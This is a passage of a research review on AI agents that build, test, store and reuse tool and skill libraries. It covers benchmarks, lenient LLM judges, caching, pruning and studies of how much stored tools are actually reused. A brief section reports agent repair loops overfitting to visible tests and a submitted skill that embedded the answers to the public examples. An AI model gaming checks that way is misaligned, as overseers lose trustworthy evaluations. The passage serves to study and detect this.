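*EvolveTool-Bench* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, April 2026) tests each configuration on 99 tasks, divided into nine sessions of 11. The tasks involve invented file formats, a mock web service and numerical computation, so a model cannot rely on remembered solutions. Each session has three tasks for existing tools, two that need a new tool, two variants in which a tool could be reused, one that combines tools, one that repeats earlier work to see whether it still succeeds, and two with awkward inputs.

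The benchmark gives every generated tool a Tool Quality Score:

**TQS = (C + R + G + Q) / 4**

C is the share of hidden unit tests that the tool passes, and R is the share of hostile or malformed inputs that it handles. G is the share of new inputs for which it returns valid output, and Q rates the code itself, including its documentation and error handling. A second formula scores the whole library:

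**Library Health = (ρᵣ + (1 − ρ_d) + π + η + γ + (1 − δ)) / 6**

- **ρᵣ** is the share of suitable tasks in which the agent reused a tool.
- **ρ_d** is the share of pairs of tools that duplicate each other.
- **π** is the share of tools with a TQS of at least 0.5.
- **η** is the share of tools that the agent ever used.
- **γ** is the share of combination tasks that succeeded.
- **δ** is the share of repeated tasks that failed.

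Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared four systems. No-Evolution has only the tools it starts with. EvoSkill improves written advice but does not write programs. One-Shot writes tools without testing them. ARISE writes tools, tests them in a sandbox and revises them.

| System | Model | Tasks completed (%) | New tools | Reuse (%) | Library Health (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Evolution | Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.7 | 0 | 48.1 | 41.4 |
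| EvoSkill | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.2 | 0 | 48.1 | 41.4 |
| One-Shot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.7 | 3 | 48.1 | 38.3 |
| ARISE | Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6 | 22 | 70.4 | 51.7 |
| No-Evolution | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7 | 0 | 51.9 | 40.1 |
| ARISE | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.2 | 13 | 66.7 | 51.2 |

Task completion varied only from 63.6% to 68.2%, while Library Health ranged from 38.3% to 51.7%. ARISE had the healthiest libraries but completed the fewest tasks with each model. Its tools still averaged a TQS of about 0.34, below the benchmark's threshold of 0.5. Correctness was the weakest part of the score, because the hidden tests caught defects that ARISE's own tests had missed.

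Kaliyev and Maryanskyy conclude that untested code is worse than no code, because One-Shot's library scored below a library with no additions. That result is based on only three tools and nine combination tasks per configuration. The outcome of one task changes Library Health by almost two points, and the two libraries are three points apart. The researchers ran no significance tests, and Kaliyev built ARISE, the system with the best score.

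The formula for tool quality is also too lenient a standard for an admission test. Its four parts count equally, so a version of parse_invoice that returned the wrong total every time could score 0.75 if it handled damaged files, always returned rows in the right form and had tidy code. An admission test should require correctness regardless of the other scores.

The other benchmark, *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, March 2026), tests whether a model can design tools from a vague request. It contains 86 working MCP servers with 508 tools, along with 2,150 tasks and 9,441 unit tests. The model receives only a plain-language description of what a server should do, and must work out which tools are needed, define their inputs and write the code. Depending on the setting, it works in a single pass or has up to ten steps in which it can run and repair its code.

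The benchmark measures whether the server starts, how closely its interface matches the original, how well its tools do on unit tests, and how useful they are to a fixed agent. All scores run from 0 to 1, and a usefulness score of 1 means the agent did as well as it did with the original tools.

| Model and setting | Server starts | Interface | Unit tests | Tests with boundary cases | Usefulness |
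|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, single pass | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.1, with repair | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single pass | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with repair | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 235B, single pass | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 235B, with repair | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

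Repair fixed almost all the servers that would not start, because a crash produces an error message the model can use. It helped much less with wrong results, especially on boundary cases. These models are about a year old, and current ones would do better.

Half of each unit-test score measures whether the output has the expected field names, and the other half measures how similar its text is to the expected output. A ledger row with the wrong month would therefore score close to 1, while a correct tool that used different field names would lose marks. The firm's own test should instead compare dates and amounts exactly.

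### How many labelled cases are enough

A labelled case is an input with a known correct answer, such as an invoice for which the bookkeeper has typed out the rows. Labelled cases are the most direct check on the second property, but passing a handful of them proves little. If a tool fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes n randomly chosen cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A parse_invoice tool that is wrong on one invoice in five would pass five random cases about a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a tool that fails on 5% of invoices, the firm would need 59 random cases.

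Choosing the test cases deliberately takes less work. One invoice from each supplier, dated so that the day is below 13 and differs from the month number, would expose the date error. But somebody has to think of the problem first. Amazon's tools, for example, still failed, mostly on rare inputs that their known cases left out.

Testing whether a skill helps an agent takes even more cases, since the agent may succeed or fail by luck. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) propose running the agent on each hidden case with and without the skill. Let D be the score with the skill minus the score without it, which lies between −1 and 1. The test starts with a stake K = 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λD/2 after every case, where λ is the size of the bet. If the skill is useless, K does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The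 registry can therefore accept the skill as soon as K reaches 20 and still keep the chance of accepting a useless one to at most 5%. With λ fixed at ½, a win (D = 1) multiplies K by 1.25, so K takes 14 wins in a row to pass 20.

Using results from SkillsBench, a benchmark of skills, Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that certifying a typical helpful skill takes 56 hidden cases, but the benchmark provides only 18. A useless skill submitted 20 times passes an otherwise valid test 42.4% of the time. Requiring stronger evidence at each new attempt cuts this to 2.4%.

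An agent's repair loop also resubmits the tool repeatedly, changing it until the tests pass. Once a test case has guided a repair, it is no longer hidden, so the final version needs to be tested on new cases. In live trials with newly generated cases, Chettupalli and Dingari's test rejected a skill that contained the answers to the public examples.

### Models and people as judges

Many tasks have no list of correct answers, so developers ask a model to judge the output. These judges tend to approve too much. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong of the National University of Singapore had 14 models assess model-written feedback on 366 buggy student programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

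If nine tools in ten are sound, a judge that approves everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time, so a simple agreement rate hides this weakness. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which evaluated 21 judges, criticises this usual measure because it makes no correction for chance. Balanced accuracy is a better measure because it averages the share of good outputs that a judge accepts and the share of bad ones that it rejects, so guessing scores 0.5.

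A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on what it is given to read. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges without the source document scored at most 0.587 in balanced accuracy, and judges with it scored at least 0.775. The gap depends on the set-up. In another test, withholding the question as well raised the score without the document from 0.645 to 0.790. Even so, a judge of parse_invoice should receive the PDF as well as the rows so that it can compare the two, but it would still have to know that the supplier is American. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) adds that a judge's ability to evaluate answers is limited by its ability to solve the problem, so a second model with the same gap in its knowledge offers little protection.

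Imperfect judging may do only limited harm. *HyperSkill* (2026) describes an agent that labels its own attempts as successes or failures and learns skills from them. Without access to correct answers, the agent performed about 88 to 97% as well as it did with them. It draws on several stored skills at once, which limits the effect of a bad one, whereas a ledger that depends on a single function lacks this protection.

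An independent reviewer can be a person or another model with different information. The model reviewer in Shen and colleagues' system raised accuracy by about eight points. People are better able to decide what a tool should do, such as which date it should put on an invoice, but they are slow. Three graduate-level annotators spent two weeks checking the data for *Tool-Genesis*. People can also be careless. Anand and colleagues report that a developer usually watches one demonstration and forms an impression.

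### How a lenient judge keeps bad tools in the library

A library can tolerate some mistakes at admission if it later removes tools that fail. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *The Blind Curator* that a lenient judge can disable this safeguard too, because the removal rule depends on recorded failures and the judge records many failures as passes.

Suppose a firm removes any tool that fails in more than 30% of its runs, and one tool actually fails in 40%. If the judge passes a fraction f of the failures, the recorded failure rate is 0.4 × (1 − f). When f exceeds 25%, the recorded rate is below 30% and the firm keeps the tool. More runs only make the firm more confident in the wrong rate. Errors in both directions are less harmful. A judge that misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures would record a failure rate of 42%, and the firm would still remove the tool. The judges in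 the Singapore study passed more than 75% of incorrect feedback, far above the 25% threshold in this example.

Zhang and colleagues tested the mechanism by adding errors to an exact, rule-based score, so that they knew what caused any change. They used a report-writing task and checked the result on code generation. Removal still worked when random errors went in both directions, but it stopped when false passes exceeded a sharp threshold. This threshold appeared in both domains and at different failure rates. They also counted separately the skills removed only because the library was full, since those removals can make a broken removal rule look active.

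The agent's overall results often stayed steady, falling only where the false passes also kept the system from creating new skills, which it does in response to failures. An operator who watches only the average score could therefore miss the fault. Zhang and colleagues recommend planting known defects and counting how many the judge passes before relying on it. The bookkeeper could change the month in ten correct rows, swap net and tax in ten more, and count how many of the twenty the judge passes.

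### Matching the checks to the failures

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, tested a combination of four checks at the technology company Tencent. Their agent learned written skills from 50 command-line tasks over five rounds. When it kept every skill, its success rate rose to 62% with 105 skills and then fell to 50% with 179. Using the checks, it reached 72% with 37 skills.

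Removing any one of the checks lowered the agent's success rate. The rate fell by 10 points without the check that replays held-out tasks with and without the new skill, by 8 without the check that the skills work well together, by 4 without a model's review for invented or contradictory advice, and by 2 without the format check. Two points correspond to one task, so the smaller differences could be chance. The agent also learned from these same tasks. On 25 separate tasks, the checked skills raised its success rate from 32% to 44%.

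Deleting bad skills afterwards recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost, partly because the agent had already used them as examples when writing new ones. Testing skills before storing them is therefore more valuable than removing bad ones later, at least for systems that learn from their own libraries.

For a program such as parse_invoice, the checks match the failures as follows.

| Failure | Check that can catch it | What the check needs |
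|---|---|---|
| A crash or a missing library | The author's own tests in a clean sandbox | Little beyond computing time |
| Wrong rows on this month's invoices | Exact comparison with labelled cases | Rows typed by the bookkeeper |
| A date in another national format | Hidden cases from every supplier | Cases that no repair has used |
| A total of 0 for a delivery note | Tests with damaged and unsuitable files | A rule for when to stop with an error |
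| Extra files or network connections | A comparison of the sandbox before and after, and a second run | A list of permitted changes |
| The wrong idea of what to record | A person's review of the requirements | Someone who knows the purpose |
| A judge that approves bad output | Planted defects | Examples known to be wrong |

A program can produce correct output and still have unwanted side effects, so these need a separate check. Static analysis can supplement the sandbox comparison. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes SemiA, a system that translates a skill's instructions and code into logical rules and checks them for unsafe sequences of actions before the skill is released.

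The firm can run the automatic checks first and ask the bookkeeper to review only the versions that pass. The bookkeeper's time is best spent on the requirements and the labelled invoices, because these remain useful if the agent later rewrites the function.

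## Storing programs and finding the right one again

Once parse_invoice has passed its admission test, the firm has to store it so that a later agent finds it when it fits a task and ignores it otherwise. Computer engineers have long dealt with a similar problem in caches, which keep the results of earlier work so that a machine doesn't have to repeat it.

### Answers, plans and programs

An agent's cache can hold answers, plans or programs, which differ in what they assume will stay the same.

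| What the cache holds | Example | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | "The firm owes this supplier €1,190" | The question and all the facts behind it |
| A plan | "Open the invoice, find the total, check the tax" | The steps, though their details can change |
| A program | parse_invoice | The rule that turns input into output, the form of the input, and any service the program calls |

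*A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) uses travel bookings to illustrate the difference between reusing an answer and reusing a plan. One user wants a ticket from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow, and another wants one from Changsha to Shanghai for tomorrow. Reusing the first user's answer would send the second to the wrong city, but the same plan works for both because the agent looks up the date, compares flights with trains and checks the user's calendar in either case.

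A program also fixes how to carry out each step. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCache, a cache that groups similar requests and has a model write a program to produce the right response to each request in a group. In a test on 10,000 shopping instructions, each with its own item and price limit, a cache that required identical requests never found a match. Another cache, which reused a stored answer whenever two requests were similar enough, did so for 91% of requests, and all of those answers were wrong. GenCache's programs handled 98% of the requests, and 98% of those responses were correct. When the wording varied as well as the item and price, the figures fell to 84% and 92%.

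### What to store with the code

The Python file alone is not enough for a later agent. An entry in the tool library might look like this:

```
tool:          parse_invoice  (name, description, input and output as before)
use for:       one supplier's printed invoice, as a PDF
do not use:    credit notes, delivery notes, handwritten invoices
example:       parse_invoice("invoices/2026-07/1043.pdf")
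dependencies:  Python and a PDF library, each at a fixed version
tests:         labelled invoices, plus documents the function must reject
```

The dependencies let the harness rebuild the environment in which the function worked, and the tests let the firm recheck the function after any change. The conditions of use protect against the most serious mistakes, but a short description often omits them.

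Shortening these entries reduces the tokens an agent uses to read them, but can increase the tokens it uses on the task. In *What Should a Skill Remember?*, Xing, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote skills while leaving the tasks unchanged. Rewrites that focused on the order of steps and checks made the skills shorter, but the agents then used 1.14 times as many tokens on the tasks themselves. A shortened skill can lose a small detail, such as a command's option or a threshold, that the agent must then rediscover by trial and error. When Xing and colleagues chose what to preserve according to the type of task, total cost fell by 7% without loss of quality on 20 held-out tasks. In parse_invoice, the note that "total" means the amount due is a detail worth keeping.

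### Three ways to look up a tool

A cache key is a description of a task or input that the system uses to look up a stored program. The lookup is a hit if a new task's key matches a stored one, and a miss if nothing matches. After a miss, which wastes some time and tokens, the agent writes new code or does the task itself. A false hit is a match with a program that does not fit the task, and it can lead to more serious problems, such as wrong figures in a ledger.

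The strictest method accepts only identical keys. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, had a small model reduce each request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation", and reused a plan only if the keywords were the same. Another small model then adapted the plan to the new task. This cut costs by 50% on average and kept about 97% of the accuracy of an agent that always planned with a large model. Zhang and colleagues also tried accepting keywords that were merely similar, using questions about companies' finances:

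| Keywords had to be | Hits | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| More than 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| More than 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Looser matching saved money because the agent reused more plans, but more of those plans were wrong for the question.

Similarity search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The choice of text to compare strongly affects the results. Li and colleagues' system, AgentReuse, first sorts requests by intent, such as booking or playing music. It then removes details like places and dates, and compares what remains with earlier requests of the same kind. If the similarity score is at least 0.75, it reuses the earlier plan with the new details. In tests, 99.3% of its matches were right, and it found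 95.1% of the requests that could reuse a plan. A system that compared the full requests found 84.3% of them.

Li and colleagues report that AgentReuse reduced latency by 93%, but this covers only the time spent generating plans, about 32 seconds each, not carrying them out. The figure also comes from a test set in which about 98% of the 2,644 requests could reuse an earlier plan, whereas they estimate that only about 30% of requests to such assistants are identical or similar. At that rate, reuse could save at most about 30% of the planning time.

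A model can also choose the tool. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* calls its store of tools a functional cache. A third model, the dispatcher, reads each new task and either picks a tool from the cache or reports that none fits. If none fits, a stronger model or a person solves the task, and the system collects such cases until it has enough to make a new tool. The dispatcher, GPT-3.5, picked the right tool 95% of the time and correctly decided whether a new tool was needed 96% of the time. However, the six kinds of task, which included sorting words and scheduling meetings, were easy to tell apart.

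### How a credit note becomes a false hit

Suppose a supplier takes back some damaged chairs and sends the firm a credit note for €240, which reduces what the firm owes. The credit note has the same letterhead as the supplier's invoices, and it has a number, a date, a table of items and a total of 240.00 with no minus sign. Similarity search matches it to parse_invoice, and a model's quick check of the page may well lead to the same choice.

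The function runs without an error and returns a row with a positive amount. The ledger now shows the firm owing €240 more instead of €240 less, so the balance is wrong by €480. The rows still add up to the total, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

A precondition check would stop it. This is a short piece of code that examines the actual input before the tool runs:

```
def fits(document):
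    title = read_title(document).lower()
    return title in {"invoice", "tax invoice", "rechnung", "facture"}

if fits(document):
    rows, total = parse_invoice(document)
else:
    handle_as_miss(document)
```

The title "Credit note" is not on the list of accepted titles, so the system treats the document as a miss, and the agent reads it directly or asks the bookkeeper. The check has to use the title because a credit note often cites the invoice it corrects, so a search of the whole page for "invoice" would accept it. Listing accepted titles is also safer than listing forbidden ones, because an unfamiliar title, such as "Kreditnota" from a Danish supplier, then causes a miss, which does much less harm than a false hit.

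GenCache stores a similar check with each program, a text pattern that a request must match. These checks can also fail. One pattern looked for a verb such as "buy" or "need" followed by an item. Given "want a wireless headphone. need it in black", the program returned "it in black" as the item to buy. Chakraborty and colleagues then had a model check every response and delete any program that produced a wrong one. Among requests with varied wording, this cut false hits from 7.8% of all hits to 4.4%, but the share of requests that the cache could handle fell from 84% to 68%. They limit GenCache to actions that a user can undo, but the user must first notice the error, as the bookkeeper would with a wrong ledger entry.

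### When a stored tool repays its cost

Let M be the cost of making a tool, F the cost of writing fresh code for one task, and U the cost of calling the tool for one task. After n tasks, the firm has spent nF without the tool or M + nU with it. The two are equal when:

**n = M / (F − U)**

If calling a tool uses as many resources as writing fresh code, the tool never saves enough to make up for the resources used to create it. M should also include failed attempts, which can account for most of it. When Chakraborty and colleagues used GenCache with an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services, it made 536 model calls to generate programs, and only 56 of those calls led to a usable program.

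The formula gives a rough answer for Amazon's warehouse tools. Kujanpää and colleagues report that the library took 800,000 tokens to build. Before the agent had tools, it produced 14,998 output tokens per alarm, and with them it produces 6,225. Therefore:

**n = 800,000 / (14,998 − 6,225) ≈ 91.2**

After 92 alarms, the library has saved more tokens than were used to make it. This counts all tokens equally, although GLM-4.7 made the tools and the figures per alarm cover only output tokens from Qwen3 32B, a smaller model. The figure for making the tools may include other types of token. If each of those tokens cost five times as much as one used on an alarm, the library would need 456 alarms to break even. The tools have now served more than 5,000 alarms, so the savings would still be about eleven times the cost of making them.

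The calculation leaves out people's time. Amazon's experts specified the logic behind the known answers, and people review a corrected tool before it goes into use. To include such work, let p be the price of a token, and let m, f and u be the numbers of tokens needed to make the tool, write fresh code and call the tool. H is the one-off cost of human work, such as labelling and review, and h is the cost of human upkeep per task. Then:

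**n = (pm + H) / (p(f − u) − h)**

If H and h are both zero, p cancels out and n = m / (f − u), so a uniform fall in model prices leaves n unchanged. Fresh code becomes cheaper by the same proportion as the tool. When the calculation includes people's time, cheaper models make a tool take longer to repay its cost, because the tokens it saves are worth less but the reviewer still costs the same.

Suppose again that parse_invoice takes 12,000 tokens to make, and also that each month writing fresh code would take 12,000 tokens and calling the function takes 1,000. By the second month, the function has saved more tokens than it took to make. Now suppose that the bookkeeper spends an hour, worth €30, on labelling and review, and that a million tokens cost €10. The function then saves 11 cents a month and takes 274 months to repay its cost. If token prices halve, it takes 547 months.

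But fresh code also needs checking. If a tested function saves the bookkeeper ten minutes of checking a month, worth €5, h becomes −5 and the function repays its cost in six months. The small firm's decision depends almost entirely on the bookkeeper's time.

### Searching among 34,000 skills

A skill's name and description take up about 100 tokens, so those of 34,000 skills would fill 3.4 million tokens. An agent can't read them all and has to search.

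Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested how well this works. They collected 34,198 skills from open-source projects and gave agents 84 tasks from SkillsBench, for which people had written suitable skills. The agents attempted every task three times under each of six increasingly realistic conditions. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded with two of the three models.

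| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| The task's own skills, for the agent to load if it chose | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| The same, mixed with irrelevant skills | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Five found by search, with the task's own skills in the collection | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Five found by search, without the task's own skills in the collection | 38.4 | 19.7 |
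| None | 35.4 | 20.5 |

Claude lost much of the skills' benefit even before it had to search for them. When the right skills were directly available, it loaded all of them in only 49% of its attempts, and adding irrelevant skills reduced this to 31%. The third model, Kimi K2.5, loaded skills much more often, but telling it to load them all did not improve its results, so it had trouble using the skills as well as choosing them.

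Results were worse when the models had to search for skills. The best search method let Claude try several queries, by keyword and by meaning, and inspect the results. Its top five results contained 65.5% of the right skills on average, compared with 47.0% for a single search by meaning and 26.6% for repeated keyword searches. When the collection did not include the tasks' own skills, Claude scored only three points higher than with no skills, and the other two models scored slightly lower than with none.

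Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by having the agent attempt the task first and then combine the useful parts of what it had found into new skills. Claude's success rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection contained the right skills, but not when they were absent. The method also requires an extra attempt at every task, which removes much of the reason for storing skills.

These skills were mostly written guidance, and the ones made for the tasks nearly spelled out the solutions, so the results may differ for programs. Newer models may also choose better. But a program, like a skill, is useless if the agent never opens it, and the bookkeeper's agent would face the same choice if the firm connected it to a large shared library.

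### Merging and pruning

If a search returns five tools and three are near copies of parse_invoice, only two places remain for anything else. Somebody also has to fix the same bug in each copy. An unused tool does less damage, but it can still take another tool's place in search results, and many libraries accumulate a lot of unused tools.

Some systems check for duplicates before accepting a new skill. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes a review that compares a new skill's purpose, scope and origin with those of existing skills, even if the new skill has passed its tests. The system may then add it, merge it with an existing skill, mark it for review or give it a low priority. *SkillComposer* (2026) instead merges skills already in the library. It scores each pair for similarity in several respects and combines those that score above a threshold into a single, more general skill.

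Merging tools can make it less clear when each behavior applies. Suppose the firm's agent has written parse_credit_note, which shares most of its code with parse_invoice. Combining them would remove the duplication, but the new function must still give credit note amounts a negative sign. The firm can check this by running both tools' tests on the merged version. It is much harder to check whether a merged page of written advice has lost an exception.

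Pruning means deleting tools or skills. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared it with other kinds of upkeep in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, using agents that repeatedly improved machine-learning programs and stored written lessons as they went. Deleting lessons the agent had not selected for five rounds in a row improved results by 4.1% on average, compared with an unmanaged library. Turning proven lessons into permanent rules added 3.0%, and merging similar lessons added 2.2%. In one setting, the pruned library ended with 31 lessons and the unmanaged one with 312.

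A skill's average effect can be a poor guide to whether it should be removed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Not All Skills Help*, 2026) ran agents on 15 practice tasks with 12 random selections of skills and compared the results with and without each skill. Many skills helped with some tasks and harmed others. For example, a rule about checking music playback distracted an agent shopping for a coffee grinder of a certain size. Similarity search cannot reliably separate helpful skills from harmful ones, because both can resemble the task.

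The order of upkeep matters because a skill whose good and bad effects cancel out looks useless on average, and a pruning rule would delete it. Wang and colleagues first split such skills into versions with explicit conditions of use, then delete skills with little effect, and finally merge near copies. For each new task, they hide skills that did harm on similar practice tasks. On a hard set of tasks in simulated consumer apps, GPT-5.1 completed 52.5% without skills, 49.9% with an earlier method of managing them and 66.4% with theirs. Most of the gain came from choosing skills for each task, although five templates that the researchers wrote by hand may also have contributed.

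A pruning rule also has to suit how often tools are needed. Tam and colleagues' agents worked on one problem at a time and started each with an empty library, so five rounds without use suggested that a tool was no longer needed. The small firm needs parse_invoice once a month, and its agent may do hundreds of other jobs in between, so the same rule would delete the function within days. The firm could instead delete a tool only after it has gone unused for more than a year, which would keep even a tool for the annual accounts. When GenCache runs out of space, it deletes the program that has gone unused for longest but keeps the examples from which a model wrote it, so a model can write it again.

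## Whether stored tools are reused and improve results

A firm gains nothing from carefully testing, indexing and pruning its tools if its agents rarely use them or would do just as well without them. Many papers on tool libraries report only that an agent with a library scored higher than one without. To find out whether the library caused the difference, researchers must check what the agent took from it.

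### The argument for keeping tools

The case for keeping a tool such as parse_invoice rests on four premises:

- The same kind of task comes up again.
- The agent finds the right tool and chooses to use it.
- The stored tool is more accurate, faster or cheaper than code written afresh.
- Looking after the tool costs less than it saves.

The firm receives invoices every month, so the task recurs. The agent may not find the stored tool, since agents often fail to load the right skill even when it is available. Whether the tool is worth maintaining depends mostly on the bookkeeper's time. Results so far conflict on whether a stored program works better than a newly written one. Amazon's tools made its warehouse agent faster and more accurate, but in EvolveTool-Bench the system with the healthiest libraries completed the fewest tasks.

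An agent with a library can score higher for at least three reasons:

- **Direct reuse.** The agent runs a stored program in a later task, or copies it unchanged. A program that appears in n + 1 solutions has n reuses, because the first appearance is only a use.
- **Reuse as an example.** The agent reads a stored program and writes a new one modelled on it. Some researchers call this soft reuse.
- **Extra attempts.** A system that builds a library usually calls the model more often, which gives it more chances to find the answer.

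Extra attempts alone can raise a system's score substantially. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the system can recognise a correct answer, then k independent attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent with a 25% chance of solving each task in one attempt would solve about 58% of tasks if given three. A library system that made three attempts per task could therefore more than double its score without using any stored tools.

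### Mathematical libraries with almost no reuse

LEGO-Prover (2024) translates proofs from English into a formal language that the program Isabelle can check. It stores lemmas (small proved statements) so that later proofs can use them. TroVE (2024) answers mathematical questions by writing Python programs, and it stores helper functions. Both systems scored higher than earlier methods, and their developers credited the libraries of stored lemmas and functions.

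Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted how often the systems reused what they had stored. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but in the released logs of solved problems, only 1,233 of them, about 6%, reached the part of the system that writes proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. When they matched lemmas by name alone to allow for edits, the count rose to six, and no name appeared in more than two solutions.

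TroVE reused slightly more. Its final libraries contained 15 functions, all from three of the seven branches of mathematics in the test. Across 3,201 questions, the agent reused these functions three times in correct answers. It reused a function that checks for perfect squares once and one that checks for prime numbers twice.

These counts could miss indirect benefits, such as a lemma that serves as a model for a new one. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore ran each system with reuse disabled (an ablation). They gave every LEGO-Prover problem its own database, so nothing learned on one problem could help with another. This version solved only one problem fewer than the original over two runs on 12 problems, with 50 attempts at each.

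TroVE normally generates 15 programs per question and takes a majority vote on their answers. Five programs ignore the library, five create a new function and five import a stored one. The ablation removed the imports but kept 15 attempts, with eight programs ignoring the library and seven creating a function. Accuracy rose in three of the four branches of mathematics tested, and the rise was statistically significant in two. It fell slightly in geometry, where the library held no functions, only lines that load standard Python packages. The vote among 15 attempts probably explains most of TroVE's original advantage.

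The LEGO-Prover ablation covered only 12 problems, which gave the library less chance to prove useful than hundreds would have. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also warn that the test questions may have offered little to reuse. They inspected the questions given to TroVE and suspected that the questions were too varied, and that standard Python packages already covered what they had in common. The results are therefore better evidence about whether tasks recur than about whether a model can write a reusable function. A library suits a folder of invoices from the same suppliers much better than a collection of competition problems.

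A follow-up study, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), ran LEGO-Prover with three newer models and again found no direct reuse. To detect imitation, it measured the share of a lemma's words that would have to change for the lemma to appear in a finished proof. Lemmas retrieved for a problem resembled its solution more closely than other lemmas did, so the model was making some use of them. But retrieved lemmas were no more likely than others to resemble the solutions of two different problems; the model had written lemmas that each suited one problem.

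LEGO-Prover also used more computing power per attempt than Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method without a library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimate that it used about 6 times as much with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after they cut LEGO-Prover's attempts to match Draft-Sketch-Prove's computing budget.

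| Model and share of the test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover did better than the other method when both made the same number of attempts, but not when both had the same budget. These models are old, and a current one might reuse stored lemmas more readily. But with any model, a comparison that doesn't count the budget used to build the library will favour the method that builds it.

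### Executable tools for websites

Stored tools should be more useful on websites than on competition problems, because many tasks on the same site involve the same searches and forms. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested three collections of web tools with five models. People wrote the first collection, which gives agents more than 2,000 ways to send requests directly to the websites' servers. GPT-4o wrote the second, SkillWeaver, and GPT-5-mini wrote the third, WALT. The tools in these two collections mostly repeat sequences of clicks and typing in a browser.

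The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without and with tools on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic tasks on copies of five kinds of website. The scores without tools differ because the three collections come with different agent software.

| Model using the tools | Human-made | SkillWeaver, made by GPT-4o | WALT, made by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 | 52.9 → 50.9 |
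| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 26.0 → 27.3 | 46.2 → 46.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 → 42.7 | 32.8 → 30.4 | 44.5 → 46.6 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 → 31.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 | 35.3 → 40.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 11.0 → 13.1 | 24.4 → 28.6 |

The human-made tools raised every model's score by at least 12 points. The model-made tools mainly helped models weaker than the one that made them. GPT-5-mini's tools, for example, helped the three models that did worse than GPT-5-mini without tools, but made no difference to GPT-5-mini itself and slightly hurt GPT-5.

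Lou and colleagues then varied which model made the tools, using one website for each of the two model-made collections. GPT-5's tools raised GPT-5-nano's success rate by about 8 points on one site and 12 on the other, but raised GPT-5's own rate by only about one point on each. Apparently, a weaker model can gain some of a strong model's ability by using its tools, but the strong model gains little because it could work out most of the same things again. To save money, the small firm could have an expensive model write parse_invoice and a cheap one run it every month, much as *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* proposed in 2023.

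The gap between the human-made and model-made tools has more than one possible cause. The human-made tools sent requests directly to a server, which don't depend on a page's layout, while the model-made tools replayed recorded clicks, which fail if a button is missing. The human-made collection also covered more of what the websites can do. Model-made tools that used the same direct connections might work equally well. The parse_invoice tool is closer to that kind because it reads a file rather than a web page.

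Agents never called a large portion of SkillWeaver's tools on WebArena tasks. Many of these tools performed a whole job in one function, such as finding certain products and marking them as on sale. Few later tasks needed that exact combination of steps, and the functions often failed if the page was not in the expected state. Lou and colleagues recommend storing shorter, predictable operations and letting the agent decide how to combine them. Agents combined two or more human-made tools on 52% of tasks, compared with 25% for SkillWeaver's tools and 18% for WALT's.

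The tools also generally increased token use, most of all in the large human-made collection, because the agent had to read about tools before choosing one. Only WALT, with about eight tools per website, reduced the average number of steps per task.

### Executable skills for robots

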